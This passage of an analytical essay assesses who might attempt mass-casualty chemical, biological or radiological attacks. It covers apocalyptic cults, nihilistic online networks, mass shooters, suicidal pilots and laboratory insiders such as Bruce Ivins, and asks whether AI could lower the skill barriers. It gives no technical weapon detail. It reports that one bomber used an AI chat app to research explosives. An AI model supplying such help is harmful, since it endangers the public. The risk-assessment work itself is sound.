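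A lack of tacit knowledge hampered Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological attacks, which caused no known deaths. The group also sought nuclear weapons and a machine to cause earthquakes, but obtained neither. Its chemists did succeed in making sarin, a nerve agent, which members released in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. The attack killed seven people, and an eighth victim died in 2008.

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Early counts put the number of dead at 12, the figure Torres uses, and later counts put it at 13, the figure Kallenborn and Ackerman use. The toll reached 14 in March 2020, when a woman whom the gas had left with severe brain damage died. Estimates of the number injured range from about 5,000 to more than 6,000.

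It is less clear how this attack served the cult's beliefs. Torres describes it as an attempt to set off the apocalypse, but a Japanese court found that Asahara wanted to disrupt a police raid he knew was coming. Mark Juergensmeyer, a sociologist who interviewed members after the attack, concluded that they expected outside powers to cause the apocalypse and wanted to be among the survivors who would rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Apocalyptic belief can explain why the cult built such weapons without explaining why it used one when it did.

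Because of the impending raid, members had only about two days to prepare and used a hastily made, impure agent, so the fourteen deaths are a poor measure of the most Aum could have done with more time. Its failures with biological weapons are better evidence that motive, money and scientists are not enough, because the cult worked on those weapons for years without police interference. But Aum lacked skill, which better tools might provide, so its record is least reassuring about a future in which expert help is easy to get.

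### RISE and the Palm Springs bombing

RISE had a similar ambition and almost no resources. Its founders, two teenage college students in Chicago, wanted to kill off humanity with disease and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries. By the time police arrested them in January 1972, the plan had shrunk to an attack on the Chicago area. Some of their recruits became frightened and went to the authorities. The founders fled the country before trial. The case is good evidence that people can form such an aim without a wealthy cult behind them, but RISE never came close to carrying it out.

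On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and, by Lawfare's count, injuring four people. He left his own explanation for the attack. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) identifies him as an adherent of efilism, a name from "life" spelled backwards.

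Accounts of the case describe three overlapping beliefs. Anti-natalists think it is wrong to bring new people into existence, which requires only not having children. Promortalists, as Bartkus considered himself, think it is better not to exist. Efilists want to end all sentient life because it suffers. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* reports that efilists would press a button to erase the world, and includes a guess that there are only a few hundred of them. Efilism is close to the negative utilitarian motive that Kallenborn and Ackerman had not yet seen in any non-state actor. It goes further than their examples, because killing every human would still leave animals suffering.

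Bartkus's attack was small compared with what his beliefs called for. His target, a fertility clinic, was symbolic, and he put up a website with an FAQ that explained efilism and answered objections. GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, concludes that he knew the ideology was almost unknown outside a few fringe online spaces. Someone who wants everyone dead has no obvious need to persuade anyone, yet Bartkus behaved much like a conventional terrorist seeking publicity, at least in this attack. The FBI described him as having "nihilistic ideations", but he made a moral argument about suffering, unlike much of what circulates in online nihilist networks.

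Bartkus also used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions nearly four months before the attack, according to records cited in the Justice Department's June 2025 press release, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors did not name the application or describe its answers, so the cited records do not show how much it helped him.

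He may also have had human help. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, a Washington state man who shared his views, sent him large quantities of a chemical used in explosives and stayed at his home for two weeks. No court tested the allegation. Park died in pretrial custody on 24 June 2025, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* (2025).

### Passive believers and reluctant partners

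Beliefs like these have existed for a long time, but most believers don't act on them. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify two reasons. The simpler is that most people who expect the end of the world think God, nature or some other outside force will bring it about, so they are content to prepare themselves and wait. Only the minority who think they must do the destroying themselves are dangerous.

Religious believers often hold that the timing of the apocalypse is not theirs to choose, which strongly discourages them from trying to bring it about. This restraint is weaker for negative utilitarians and extreme environmentalists, who have no prophecy to wait for. Negative utilitarians expect no outside rescue and see every year of waiting as another year of suffering. Extreme environmentalists who believe that species are disappearing permanently have a similar reason to act quickly. Both ideologies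 have had very few violent followers.

The need for agreement also makes such attacks less likely. A catastrophic attack has so far been much harder for one person than for a team, and the members of a team usually have to share its aim. People join ordinary terrorist groups for many reasons, including family ties, romance and the search for excitement, but Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that many would help destroy the world for such reasons. That leaves ideology to hold the group together, and few ideologies lead to that aim. RISE failed to get agreement from all its recruits, some of whom reported the plan after hearing it.

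Aum Shinrikyo suggests that the difficulty of recruiting people who share an apocalyptic aim does not always stop a cult. Most of its followers knew nothing about the weapons. Those who did were used to obeying Asahara, and some may have had only a vague idea of what he ultimately wanted. A cult can rely on secrecy and obedience instead of agreement, at least until someone defects or the police intervene. In the Palm Springs case, if the allegations against Park were true, Bartkus needed only one like-minded partner and was able to find him even though very few people held their beliefs.

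If one person could carry out such an attack alone, they wouldn't need anyone else to agree, so the potential attackers would include people whose reasons no group would ever adopt. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention severe depression or trauma that turns into hatred of everyone, delusions in which a voice orders the end of the world, and belief systems that make sense only to the person who holds them. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want humanity gone. Torres suspects that people with private grievances are the most common kind of potential world-destroyer, and includes some school shooters among them.

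Torres gives a calculation that shows how quickly numbers matter, though it concerns accidents. Suppose that *n* people each have a device that could destroy the world, and that each has an independent chance *p* of setting it off in a given decade. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 500 people each have a 1% chance of accidentally setting off a doomsday weapon, the chance that at least one of them does is about 99%. With 50 people it is about 39%, and with five about 5%. The same formula would apply to deliberate use. But the weapon does not exist, and the warning depends on the assumption that using it takes no effort. Torres often asks whether a past attacker would have pressed a "doomsday button", and that question has the same weakness. Kaczynski might well have pressed one, but this would be evidence only that he wished for the outcome, which falls well short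 of intent. A real attack takes money, skill and patience, and few would-be attackers persist for long.

### How likely is existential harm?

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, at least in the near to medium term. They consider three routes. First, an attacker could try to destroy humanity directly or trick states into a nuclear war, but this would take scientific and organisational ability far beyond that of a typical terrorist group, even one with a state sponsor. Second, an attacker could sabotage humanity's defence against some other disaster, for instance by delaying a mission to deflect an asteroid. That might take only ordinary explosives, but it matters only if an asteroid is already on its way. Third, terrorists with limited aims could cause existential harm by accident if governments reacted so strongly that they neglected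 other dangers or created new ones, which would also require rare circumstances.

The argument is persuasive about extinction but much less reassuring about mass-casualty attacks. An attacker who killed only 0.01% of the world's population would still kill about 800,000 people. The two authors were writing in 2023 and named artificial intelligence as one of the advances that might lower the barriers considerably. Their estimate describes how hard such an attack was at the time, and they expected that to change.

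Torres accepts that few people want to destroy the world but is more worried about them, mainly because technology is becoming more powerful and easier to obtain. More people will therefore be able to act on wishes that used to be harmless. Torres also expects the number of such people to grow. Climate change and the loss of species could push radical environmentalists towards violence and make prophecies of floods, famine and disease seem to be coming true. Juergensmeyer's research supports part of this, finding that people are more likely to see a crisis as a cosmic struggle when it threatens their identity, when defeat is unthinkable and when ordinary action seems hopeless.

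Some of Torres's evidence is weaker. A 2010 poll found that 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, but such belief is usually passive and has coexisted with very little apocalyptic violence. Torres also cites a study that traced the Syrian civil war, and through it the rise of the Islamic State, partly to a drought worsened by climate change. Other researchers have since disputed that link.

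A decade later, START's record of CBRN attacks does not show the predicted growth in apocalyptic and environmentalist violence. However, that record would not include anyone who wanted everyone dead but saw no way to achieve it.

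## Nihilistic online networks, mass shooters and suicidal attackers

Most people who kill strangers at random have no theory about the future of humanity, but they lack many of the restraints on terrorist organisations because they have no territory or supporters to lose and often expect to die. Nearly all have used guns, knives or vehicles. Whether they would turn to CBRN weapons if these became easier to make depends largely on what they want from an attack.

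### The FBI's category

In spring 2025, US federal law enforcement began to describe some suspects as nihilistic violent extremists. The FBI uses the term for people who commit crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. In written evidence to a Senate subcommittee, FBI director Kash Patel ranks them alongside violent anarchists as the greatest domestic extremist threat (Patel, 2026, *Statement of Kash Patel*).

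Nihilistic attackers may commit violence for its own sake, whereas ideological terrorists use it to achieve something else, such as a change of government. Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, by analysts at ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, gives the example of a 16-year-old in Finland who livestreamed himself stabbing girls at school. In a manifesto believed to be his, he wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and gave no political reason.

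The FBI's caseload has grown quickly. In May 2025 the bureau reported more than 250 investigations into 764, the best-known of the networks (ABC News, *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'*, 2025). By December it had more than 350 into 764 and similar groups, according to *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a report from NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre. On 18 November 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a House committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of this kind and that cases had risen by about 85% during the year, according to the news agency IANS (*US*, 2026).

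These figures do not show a consistent trend. If pending cases rose 85% to 1,474, there were about 800 at the start of 2026, more than twice the number reported in December, so the FBI was probably counting different things. The arrest figures are just as hard to interpret. Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year* quotes Patel as reporting that arrests rose almost 500% in 2025, but that arrests related to 764, which accounted for most of the cases, rose only 20%. The "nihilistic violent extremism" label came into use that spring, which could explain the jump even if the amount of crime had barely changed.

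Counts of violence are more useful here than counts of investigations. PERIL's *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026), from a research lab at American University in Washington, lists 210 plots and attacks linked to nihilistic extremism between 2014 and mid-November 2026. There were 8 in 2023 and 69 in 2026, spread over 26 countries. The 108 attacks that went ahead killed 228 people, or about two per attack, which is close to the average for the CBRN attacks in START's database. Given that death toll, at most 22 of the attacks could have killed ten or more people, so most of these attackers fell far short of a mass-casualty attack.

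ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) attributes 16 incidents, or 22% of the year's total, to subcultures of nihilistic violence. This was the most common identified motive, although about half of the incidents had no clear motive.

### How the networks recruit and confer status

The 764 network mostly extorts children. According to FBI warnings summarised by IANS, offenders befriend victims, typically aged 10 to 17, on social media and gaming platforms, then blackmail them into increasingly harmful acts. Jacob Ware's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, published by Just Security, quotes researchers who say some victims go on to abuse and recruit others. Members gain standing by producing and sharing images of real violence. PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) finds that recruiters also use such images to wear down victims' resistance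 and keep control of them.

A second subculture grew out of online interest in true crime. Most of that community is harmless, but its fringe treats mass killers as celebrities and makes fan art of them. In PERIL's analysis of 214 incidents, 47 had links to the community and 120 to violent imagery. The 21 with links to both accounted for 28% of all deaths, though one or two very deadly attacks could explain much of that share.

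Other networks have a more obvious ideology. The Order of Nine Angles, an occult movement that began in Britain, combines Satanism, neo-Nazism and accelerationism, the belief that violence should hasten the collapse of society. Researchers cited by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point have found its influence in groups that the FBI calls nihilistic. New Zealand listed it as a terrorist entity in December 2025. Terrorgram, a set of neo-Nazi channels on the messaging service Telegram, honoured far-right mass killers as "saints", which let isolated followers imagine their own fame after death. Britain banned it in 2024, and the United States designated it a terrorist organisation in January 2025.

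The Maniac Murder Cult is an international neo-Nazi group. From about September 2021, one of its leaders, a Georgian named Michail Chkhikvishvili, circulated a manifesto in which he encouraged mass violence, including school shootings, and boasted that he had "murdered for the white race". As in 764 and Terrorgram, followers could earn admiration from strangers by hurting someone and making sure those strangers knew about it.

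### Objections to the label

Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, calls the term a contradiction because nihilists believe nothing has a purpose, while the FBI's definition requires a goal. He also objects that the category combines people who have little in common except the websites they use. Members of 764 mostly want status and sexual gratification, so Clifford does not consider them extremists. The Maniac Murder Cult and a similar group, No Lives Matter, want society to collapse so that white supremacists can take over. No Lives Matter publicly broke with 764 in 2024, partly because 764 did not follow its ideology closely enough.

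The journalist Ken Klippenstein, in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, describes the label "nihilistic violent extremist" as a euphemism that lets the Trump administration draw attention away from far-right violence. Ware considers this overstated, since officials had been struggling to classify such cases for years, but concedes that the label can hide white supremacy. He cites a Wisconsin teenager whom the FBI called a nihilistic violent extremist, though he was accused in 2025 of murdering his parents to fund a plot to kill the president and "save the white race".

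The government's usage supports part of this objection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes* calls the Maniac Murder Cult a "racially motivated violent extremist group", although federal authorities have also classed it as nihilistic. Researchers also disagree about the definition. PERIL identifies four kinds, from the view that the phenomenon does not exist to definitions that include anyone seeking society's collapse. Its own definition covers people who attack whether or not they think the violence will help a movement.

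The FBI's 1,474 pending cases are weak evidence of how many people would carry out a mass-casualty attack, because a large share of them involve extortion. An accelerationist who wants society to collapse has a strategic reason to want a weapon that could kill thousands, but a teenager seeking status in 764 has no such reason and can impress the group with far less effort by extorting another child.

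### Documented interest in poisons

The clearest case is that of Chkhikvishvili, who pleaded guilty in federal court in Brooklyn in November 2025 (case 24-CR-286). In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison for soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and ricin. According to the Justice Department, he began planning a New Year's Eve attack in New York in November 2023, in which someone else would give poisoned sweets to children from racial minorities. The person he tried to recruit was an undercover FBI employee. In January 2024 he changed the target to Jewish children.

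Chkhikvishvili wanted the children dead, but the case does not show that he or his group could have poisoned anyone. He also asked the undercover employee to carry out bombings and arson, so poison was one of several methods that interested him. Unlike an attacker who means to die, he wanted someone else to take the risk.

Two attackers who cited Chkhikvishvili used simpler weapons than poison. In August 2024 a man stabbed five people outside a mosque in Eskisehir, Turkey. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot one student dead and injured another at Antioch High School in Nashville, then killed himself. The Justice Department does not say whether either attacker had seen Chkhikvishvili's material on poisons.

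The Southport attack in England is stronger evidence about weapon choice, because the attacker had a toxin at home. In July 2024 a 17-year-old stabbed three young girls to death at a dance class. Police then found a crude preparation of ricin in his bedroom, according to the public inquiry into the attack (Southport Inquiry, 2026). The prosecutor could identify no political or religious cause and said his purpose was "mass murder as an end in itself". Daily Dispatch's *UK teen jailed for minimum of 52 years* (2025) reports that the judge thought he would probably have used the ricin.

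The case shows that a violent teenager with no cause and no group may try to make a toxin. But on the day of the attack he took a knife. He may have thought the ricin was not ready, in which case better technical help might have led him to use it. Or he may have wanted to kill people face to face, in which case such help would probably have made no difference.

*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment that counted more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. Far-right extremists in the United States have shown some interest in radiological devices, but plots have been rare. None of the cases described here involved a pathogen that could spread from person to person.

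### What mass shooters have in common

School shooters and other mass shooters are a larger and better-studied group. *A Terrorism of Vengeance* (Ware, 2025) argues that the FBI's category fits many of them, although governments have not usually treated school shootings as terrorism. Datasets on mass shooters go back much further than the category does.

Jillian Peterson and James Densley, who founded the Violence Project, a US research centre, studied 172 people who carried out public mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. They counted only shootings that killed at least four people. About 30% of the shooters had been suicidal beforehand, and another 39% became suicidal during the attack. Among the shooters who were school pupils, 92% were suicidal before or during the attack. More than 80% of all the shooters had been in a noticeable crisis.

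In a 2018 study for the FBI, James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun examined 63 active shooters from 2000 to 2013. They identified a grievance in 79% of the cases and suicidal thoughts or behaviour before the attack in 48%. In 64%, the shooter had singled out at least one victim. The rate of suicidality may be lower partly because the study used a different definition, under which an active shooter need not kill anyone.

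A person who expects to die is harder to deter with prison or retaliation. Simon Purdue, a terrorism scholar quoted by Ware, argues that nihilism removes the instinct for self-preservation that stops many extremists from attacking. But suicidal feelings are common, and very few people who have them harm anyone else. Neither dataset compares the shooters with similar people who did not attack, so the high percentages do not show how to predict who will become a shooter.

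Imitation is also common. PERIL found that 131 of the 210 plotters and attackers it studied, or 62%, had praised, copied or identified with an earlier killer. In 88 cases the model was the 1999 Columbine school shooting, which happened before many of these attackers were born. Some copied the killers' clothes, wrote names on their weapons or timed their attack for an anniversary. The most common tribute was a public post online, which suggests that many wanted an audience and perhaps fame of their own.

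The 62% figure is too high to apply to mass attackers in general. PERIL can include a case because the attacker was inspired by an earlier nihilistic attacker, which makes imitation more likely to appear in its data. School attacks also get more detailed press coverage, which PERIL warns may explain part of the difference between school attackers (68% showed such admiration) and others (48%). Even so, 88 references to one attack strongly suggest a good deal of copying.

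### Pilots who crashed deliberately

Shooters usually have to obtain a weapon, but a suicidal airline pilot already controls something that can kill a hundred people or more. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately flew it into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. He killed more than twice as many people as the deadliest mass shooter in US history. In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner crashed it in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. Other cases are uncertain, such as the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, where US and Egyptian investigators disagreed about whether a pilot deliberately brought down the plane.

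Pilots are useful evidence because they could carry out a mass-casualty attack without new skills, an accomplice or months of preparation. In an anonymous survey of airline pilots that Alexander Wu and colleagues published in 2016, 4.1% of about 1,850 respondents reported having suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. If that is even roughly typical, thousands of pilots have at some point been both suicidal and able to kill everyone on board, yet only a handful are known to have done it.

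This suggests that few suicidal people want to take strangers with them, but it is much less reassuring about how many deaths one of them can cause. The comparison with the general public is also imperfect, because airlines screen pilots and a second pilot is normally in the cockpit. The pilots who deliberately crashed used a machine they already operated every day, and none is known to have looked for a more destructive weapon. The closest CBRN parallel would therefore be a suicidal scientist who already works with a dangerous agent, rather than a teenager who would have to start from nothing.

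### Would they switch weapons?

Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, because wanting to cause mass harm takes no specialised knowledge. Applied to people who attack at random, this argument suggests that some would kill far more victims if they knew how. Many have already shown that they will kill strangers, many expect to die, few have supporters to offend, and some admire killers partly for the number of people they killed. On this view, AI that supplied the missing skill could enable some future shooters to carry out much deadlier attacks.

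The argument is plausible for some of these people, but it assumes that most of them want as many deaths as possible. Often they seem to want something more personal. In the FBI study, most shooters had at least one specific victim in mind. About 70% of the plots and attacks in PERIL's list targeted schools, where a teenage attacker's grievance may have begun. A poison or a disease would be a poor way to confront specific people, and the attacker might not see the result.

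Guns also offer control, recognition and a script to follow. A shooter can copy the Columbine killers' clothes and weapons and choose when to attack. He can also livestream the attack, as the Antioch attacker did with part of his. Someone who releases a toxin may wait days to learn whether it worked, and investigators may at first mistake the deaths for natural illness or an accident. An attacker who wanted fame could claim responsibility, but would have to stay alive or leave a message, and people might not believe the claim.

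Availability also affects which weapons attackers use. In Peterson and Densley's data, 77% of the shooters had bought at least some of their guns legally. Where guns are harder to get, attackers have often turned to knives, as in Southport, Eskisehir and the Finnish school. These cases suggest that an attacker who cannot get a gun tends to choose a simpler weapon, even if it kills fewer people. One would expect the opposite from people determined to kill as many as possible, though a knife may have been the only other weapon these attackers could manage.

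Time is another obstacle. Among the shooters in the FBI study whose planning time could be established, 77% had planned for a week or longer. Only 46% had spent that long on preparations such as obtaining weapons. These attacks are therefore not usually impulsive, but a week or a month of planning is short compared with the time a serious biological weapon would take, and few would-be attackers persist for a year. A suicidal crisis may also pass, or end in suicide, before a long project is finished. AI might shorten the work, but as Alexe notes, it does not remove the physical constraints.

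Youth also makes long projects harder. The median age in PERIL's cases is 18 in the United States and 16 elsewhere. Few people that age have money, a private place to work or laboratory experience, and many live with parents or attend a school where someone may notice what they are doing. That protection failed badly in the Southport case, where several agencies knew the attacker was dangerous and his parents saw some of the items in his room without recognising what they were for.

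Even a small share of attackers switching to CBRN weapons could matter. If one in fifty of the 69 plotters and attackers whom PERIL counted in 2026 had chosen a CBRN weapon, there would have been one or two such attempts that year. Most such attempts would probably fail, but one successful attack with a transmissible agent could cause far more deaths than all 108 completed attacks combined. The attackers most likely to try are accelerationists and the few people who are patient and already have some relevant training.

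Imitation could also make past behaviour a bad guide to future attacks. At the moment it keeps attackers using guns, because the killers they admire used guns. If someone with no ideological cause became famous for killing many people with poison, others could copy that instead. The long record of failed ricin plots has not yet given them such a model.

### How to tell whether attackers were switching

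The share of nihilistic and suicidal attackers who choose CBRN weapons is a better measure of switching than the number of CBRN plots, which could rise just because the number of violent people is growing. If that share rose from year to year, especially among people who already owned guns or could easily get them, it would be good evidence that attackers had come to prefer CBRN weapons. The count would have to include failed and interrupted plots, since police or others stopped 49% of the plots in PERIL's data before anyone carried them out. Talk about poisons, or questions put to a chatbot, would be much weaker evidence, because people can be curious about these weapons without intending to use them.

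Investigators could test the latent-pool argument now by examining the devices of people who carried out ordinary shootings and stabbings. If many of them had seriously looked into CBRN weapons and given up because the work was too hard, that would suggest a lack of skill held them back, and better AI could change their choice. If hardly any had looked, the argument would be much weaker. PERIL's list of admired attackers offers another test. The six attacks cited most often all involved guns, and if a poisoning joined them, some of the next imitators would probably try poison.

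## Scientists and other insiders

A scientist who works with a dangerous pathogen already has much of what an outside attacker would have to acquire. The employer provides the equipment and material, and the scientist gains tacit knowledge through years of supervised practice. Colleagues expect to see the scientist in the laboratory, so they have little reason to ask questions.

Insiders then mainly lack intent, which is very rare. Righetti counts about 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates and guesses that a fifth of them, 30,000 people, could make a virus in a laboratory. Yet the best-known biological attack attributed to an insider happened 25 years ago, and no court has ruled on who did it.

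### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores, the dormant form of a bacterium that can kill people who inhale it. Two, postmarked 18 September, went to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the New York Post. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to the US senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Investigators believe a fifth envelope reached American Media, a publisher in Florida, but they never found it.

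At least 22 people caught anthrax and five of them died, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The dead were a photo editor at American Media, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and one Washington mail centre stayed shut for more than two years.

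The notes in the envelopes were written as if by Islamist terrorists, but they also warned the reader. The first two said to take penicillin, and the later two said the powder was anthrax. A sender who wanted as many deaths as possible would have had little reason to give a warning, so the letters look more like an attempt to cause fear than a mass-casualty attack.

Investigators examined more than 1,000 people, including Steven Hatfill, who had worked at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The government eventually paid him $5.8 million for wrongly targeting him. By 2007 genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask of spores kept by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same laboratory.

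Much of the other evidence against Ivins was circumstantial. He had worked alone late at night in the days before each mailing, which was unusual for him. He often mailed packages from distant towns under false names. The letters came from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, close to an office of a student sorority that had obsessed him for about 40 years. He died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that he acted alone.

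### The proposed motives

The US Department of Justice thinks Ivins wanted to save his life's work. The existing anthrax vaccine was failing potency tests, critics blamed it for illness among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War, and his managers were considering moving him to work on another disease. He also felt abandoned by two colleagues he depended on emotionally. After the attacks, regulators quickly approved the vaccine and his research revived.

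Gerard Andrews, Ivins's boss at the time, disputes this. Andrews told ProPublica, which investigated the case in 2011 with two other news organisations, that the Pentagon had already approved a year's funding for a newer vaccine, Ivins's main project, and was planning to spend more than $15 million over five years. This weakens the claim that Ivins's career was in danger, but his emails show that he was worried about the vaccine work, and he could have acted on that worry even if it was mistaken.

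A court-authorised panel of psychiatrists and other experts read Ivins's medical records after his death and added revenge to the list of motives. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, the panel concluded that he wanted to punish imagined enemies, including the news media, and to make himself seem more important. In *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001*, the panel's chairman, Saathoff (2023), notes that Senator Leahy had publicly questioned the vaccine's safety, which might explain why one letter was addressed to him. Some press reports suggested greed, since Ivins shared patent rights on the newer vaccine, but his lawyer said prosecutors had privately dismissed that idea.

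If the FBI is right, the man who sent the letters was motivated by grievances and a wish to protect his career. These motives are not ideological, so a search for extremists would probably have missed him.

### Criticism of the scientific evidence

The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, to review the bureau's scientific methods. In 2011 a council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, and the Justice Department had overstated the strength of the link. Some of the matching mutations could have arisen independently in another culture. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty.

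GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its genetic comparisons, but took no position on the FBI's conclusion. Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed* reports that one of the genetic tests missed 43% of the samples it should have detected. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody did them.

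Other objections concern Ivins himself. Prosecutors said he had tried to hide his guilt by giving the FBI a misleading sample in April 2002. ProPublica found that he had made available at least three other samples that contained the telltale mutations, one of them after that date. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work helped link him to the powder, said she would have voted to acquit. In *The FBI Responds To "The Anthrax Files"*, Wiser and Detzel (2011) report that a senior FBI official defended the case, as did the lead prosecutor, Rachel Lieber, who replied that critics were picking at single pieces of a large body of evidence.

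The criticism casts more doubt on who sent the letters than on what kind of person sent them. The FBI and the committee agree that the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories used for research, so the sender probably had some connection to a laboratory. A microbiologist gave investigators a list of about twelve people who might have had the ability and equipment to make the powder, but the committee found no scientific basis for judging how much skill the work took. The case therefore supports concern about people with laboratory access more than the idea that only a leading expert could have carried out the attack.

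### Warning signs and personnel screening

Ivins first sought psychiatric treatment in 1978, two years before Fort Detrick hired him. CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press story from 2011, reports that he left his history off the laboratory's annual medical forms. But he named a former psychiatrist on other forms and signed waivers giving access to his records. Background investigators never interviewed her or read the records. The expert panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and therefore from having access to anthrax.

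Several people knew more about Ivins than his employer did. He told a therapist that he had planned to poison a former laboratory technician and changed his mind at the last minute. In 2000 a therapist stopped treating him because she feared he would kill someone, according to Saathoff. When the FBI asked scientists for help finding the sender, a microbiologist whom Ivins had stalked for years thought of him immediately and phoned the bureau. Investigators took years to focus on him and did not question his doctors and therapists until July 2008.

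His employer missed later signs too. A few months after the attacks, Ivins tested his building for anthrax without permission, found it in his own work area, cleaned it up and did not report it. The Army nevertheless gave him a security clearance in September 2004, and he could use the Ames strain until November 2007. In his last months, colleagues saw him deteriorating and said nothing.

These failures matter even if Ivins was innocent. Fraser-Liggett, who would have acquitted him, also thought he should not have had access to a potential weapon. In July 2008, after losing his laboratory access, Ivins threatened in group therapy to kill co-workers, and a search of his home found body armour and hundreds of rounds of ammunition. He was still dangerous without that access, but he was left with conventional weapons.

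Personnel screening is meant to find such people through background checks, medical disclosure and reports from colleagues. Since 2002, US law has required an FBI check on people who handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The panel recommended that people seeking clearances sign medical waivers and that investigators learn to follow up on signs of mental illness. At Fort Detrick, periodic reinvestigation became compulsory only in 2009.

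Better checks would probably have excluded Ivins, but picking out an attacker in advance is much harder. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that no member of the panel believed a typical bioterrorist profile exists. Attackers are also rare, which makes them harder to identify. Suppose 10,000 people work with dangerous agents and one of them will attack. A test that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 500 harmless people and still have a 10% chance of missing the attacker.

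Strict screening can also discourage scientists from seeking treatment or being honest about it, which would deprive employers of the information they most need. Screening covers only people whose jobs require it, so a biologist who has never worked in a secure laboratory may not be checked at all. People who leave such a laboratory still have the knowledge they gained there.

### Scientists who work for a group

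If the FBI is right, Ivins turned to violence without any organisation behind him. A terrorist group that wants scientific skill can recruit someone already trained or send a loyal member to be trained.

Aum Shinrikyo recruited science graduates, and al-Qaeda also looked for scientists. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist whom Pakistan had dismissed from its nuclear programme in 1999 because of his militant views, met Osama bin Laden before September 2001. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that Mahmood showed bin Laden a sketch of how to build a nuclear bomb, though a sketch is very far from a working bomb. Dismissing Mahmood removed his access to the programme but did not stop him from offering his knowledge to bin Laden.

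Al-Qaeda also found a biologist, Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied in the United States. An allied group in Southeast Asia introduced them, according to the US commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. Sufaat spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in Afghanistan, but he is not known to have produced a weapon. Although he was willing and had relevant training, al-Qaeda's programme had achieved little when the war began that autumn.

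The doctor arrested in the Indian state of Gujarat in November 2025 may be a more recent case of recruitment. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged him and two other men with planning to use ricin to poison people in public places. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports the agency's claims that a foreign handler had promised to make the doctor the Islamic State's leader in South Asia, and that he had turned his home into a secret laboratory. No court has convicted any of the three.

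There is little evidence of how far the alleged plot had got. Soon after the arrest, Gujarat's investigators did not know the plan, the target or how pure the substance was, according to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*. *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, says the suspect was carrying nearly 4 kg of a raw material for ricin, but the agency's statement lists four litres of an ordinary plant oil as seized. Nothing in the charges suggests that his job gave him access to a toxin, so he would be a trained recruit rather than an insider.

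A professional's presence in a terrorist group does not show that the group wants that person's scientific knowledge. In November 2026 a court in Mumbai convicted another doctor in an Islamic State case, but Prokerala's *NIA secures conviction of doctor in Maharashtra ISIS terror module case* (2026) describes a conspiracy involving propaganda, recruitment and fundraising, and does not mention poisons.

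Clear examples of a group sending a recruit to train as a biologist are hard to find. The closest parallel is the September 11 plot, for which al-Qaeda sent recruits to American flight schools. They learned enough for the attack within months, whereas a research doctorate takes years. Most plots don't last that long, and the recruit has time to lose interest or build a career they don't want to give up. Recruiting an established scientist is faster, but a scientist who refuses can report the approach to the police.

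### What terrorists studied

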